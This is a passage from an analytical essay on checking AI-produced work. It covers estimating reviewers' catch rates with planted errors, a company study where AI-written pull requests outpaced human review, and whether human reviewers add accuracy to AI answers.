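Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the share of errors a reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 36% of errors would find 12 or more of the 20 about one time in forty, and one who catches 81% would find 12 or fewer about as rarely, so the 95% interval is about 36% to 81%. Given the 9 genuine errors the reviewer found, the analysis had about 11 and the reviewer missed 2 if the rate is 81%, or it had 25 and the reviewer missed 16 if the rate is 36%. The range of missed errors would be somewhat wider if it allowed for luck in finding the 9. With 100 planted errors, of which the reviewer found 60, it would narrow to about 4 to 9, but the reviewer would have to read a much worse document.

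The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as genuine ones, which the test cannot confirm. If the planted errors are too easy to find, this assumption matters more than the sample size.

| Share of genuine errors the reviewer catches | Genuine errors in total | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, the same as planted errors | 15 | 6 |
| 45% | 20 | 11 |
| 30%, half the rate for planted errors | 30 | 21 |

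The mix of errors matters too. Suppose the reviewer found 9 of 10 planted wrong numbers and 3 of 10 planted omissions, an overall rate of 60%. If the 9 genuine errors the reviewer found consist of 8 wrong numbers and 1 omission, the reviewer has probably missed about 3 others. If they consist of 5 wrong numbers and 4 omissions, the reviewer has probably missed about 10.

The AI systems found Litvak's first set of planted errors so easily that the test was useless, so he had to delete passages as well as change them to make it harder. He does not know whether the final set resembles the errors in real papers. Huang and colleagues modelled their planted errors on mistakes that AI systems had made in a pilot study, such as citing the wrong source or overstating a finding. An organisation can do the same with errors it has found in earlier analyses, but these will not include the kinds that nobody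 has noticed.

Audit firms could also plant errors in a valuer's work, but the valuer might resent it and the budget rarely allows for a second reading. An AI-produced analysis is cheap to copy and alter, and planting errors in it doesn't risk offending a valuer.

### When the work arrives faster than anyone can review it

Checking takes time, and AI increases the amount of work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they take effect. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of pull requests and output per developer had roughly doubled.

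The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The next table applies these percentages to the growth in volume, starting from 100 changes. Its last column does not add up exactly because the percentages are rounded.

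| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with a person's written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Changes a person approved without comment | 50 | 155 |
| Changes no person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, roughly in line with the increase in reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment. This didn't require anyone to decide to review less carefully. Each reviewer did about as much careful work as before, and the rest of the new work either got no careful human review or went to automated reviewers, which covered 84% of changes by the end.

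The share of changes that developers at the company later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of follow-up fixes. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Restatements have the same weakness as a measure of audit quality. Perhaps human reviewers had been adding little, or the automated ones were good enough. Data from one company with unlimited AI budgets isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

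Auditors with limited time put the most work where the risk is highest, and a company could similarly choose in advance which changes a person must review. But someone would still have to judge the risk of the rest, and PCAOB inspectors often found mistakes in auditors' risk assessments. Reviewing a random sample of the work rated low-risk, as the inspectors do with audits, would show whether the ratings are right.

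### Whether the human becomes the weak link

The case against relying on human review is that AI systems will eventually make fewer mistakes than the people checking them, who would then change more right answers to wrong ones than they correct. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. If a reviewer with those rates checked 1,000 answers from a system that is right 95% of the time, they would catch 22 of the 50 errors but also object to 95 of the 950 correct answers. If every objection turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, accuracy would fall from 95% to 87.7%. Under that assumption, overruling the system would improve accuracy with this reviewer only if the system were wrong more than about 18.5% of the time.

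Some evidence supports the objection. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a review of 106 studies, which found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

Part of the reply is that an objection can lead to more work instead of overruling the original answer, as a valuer's contradictory finding does in an audit. If the rechecks are reliable, rechecking all 117 answers the reviewer objected to would find the 22 errors and leave the 95 correct answers unchanged. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how serious an error would be. It probably is for a $144 million write-down, but probably not for the wording of a memo.

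A reviewer can be less accurate than the system and still be useful if they make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of three online raters with AI models on 3,957 AI safety questions. The people were right 62.5% of the time and the model 65.3%, but on 12.7% of the questions the people were right and the model wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%. The errors of people and models were also less correlated (0.41) than those of two different models (0.60), so a person added more than a second model would have. However, the researchers chose questions that models often got wrong, so a stronger system would leave less for people to correct.

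Nobody has yet found a dependable way to choose which answer to believe. The researchers tried 260 combinations of methods for choosing between the two answers, and on average even the best rule for each did slightly worse than the better source alone. Giving the raters AI help made them less useful as a check on the model. On questions the model got wrong, help lowered the raters' accuracy from about 36% to 21% or 22%, depending on the kind of help, although their overall accuracy hardly changed.

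That seems to contradict the study in which specialists improved by judging an agent's evidence. But those specialists were working in their own fields and had already given an answer, while most of the help in the second study came before the raters had formed a view. Differences in the tasks and the people may also explain the results. Writing down an independent expectation before opening the AI's analysis takes little effort and records what the reviewer thought without help.

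A person may also know things about the company that the system was never given. This advantage will shrink as companies give AI systems access to their contracts and emails, though some of what people know never gets written down.

Somebody also has to answer for the result, which is a reason to keep a person in charge but doesn't make that person a good check. *READY or Not* treats the reviewer's success rate as something to measure or state openly as an assumption. A company that relies on a reviewer's signature can plant errors in the analyses every few months. If the reviewer no longer finds them, the company should stop counting the signature as a check.
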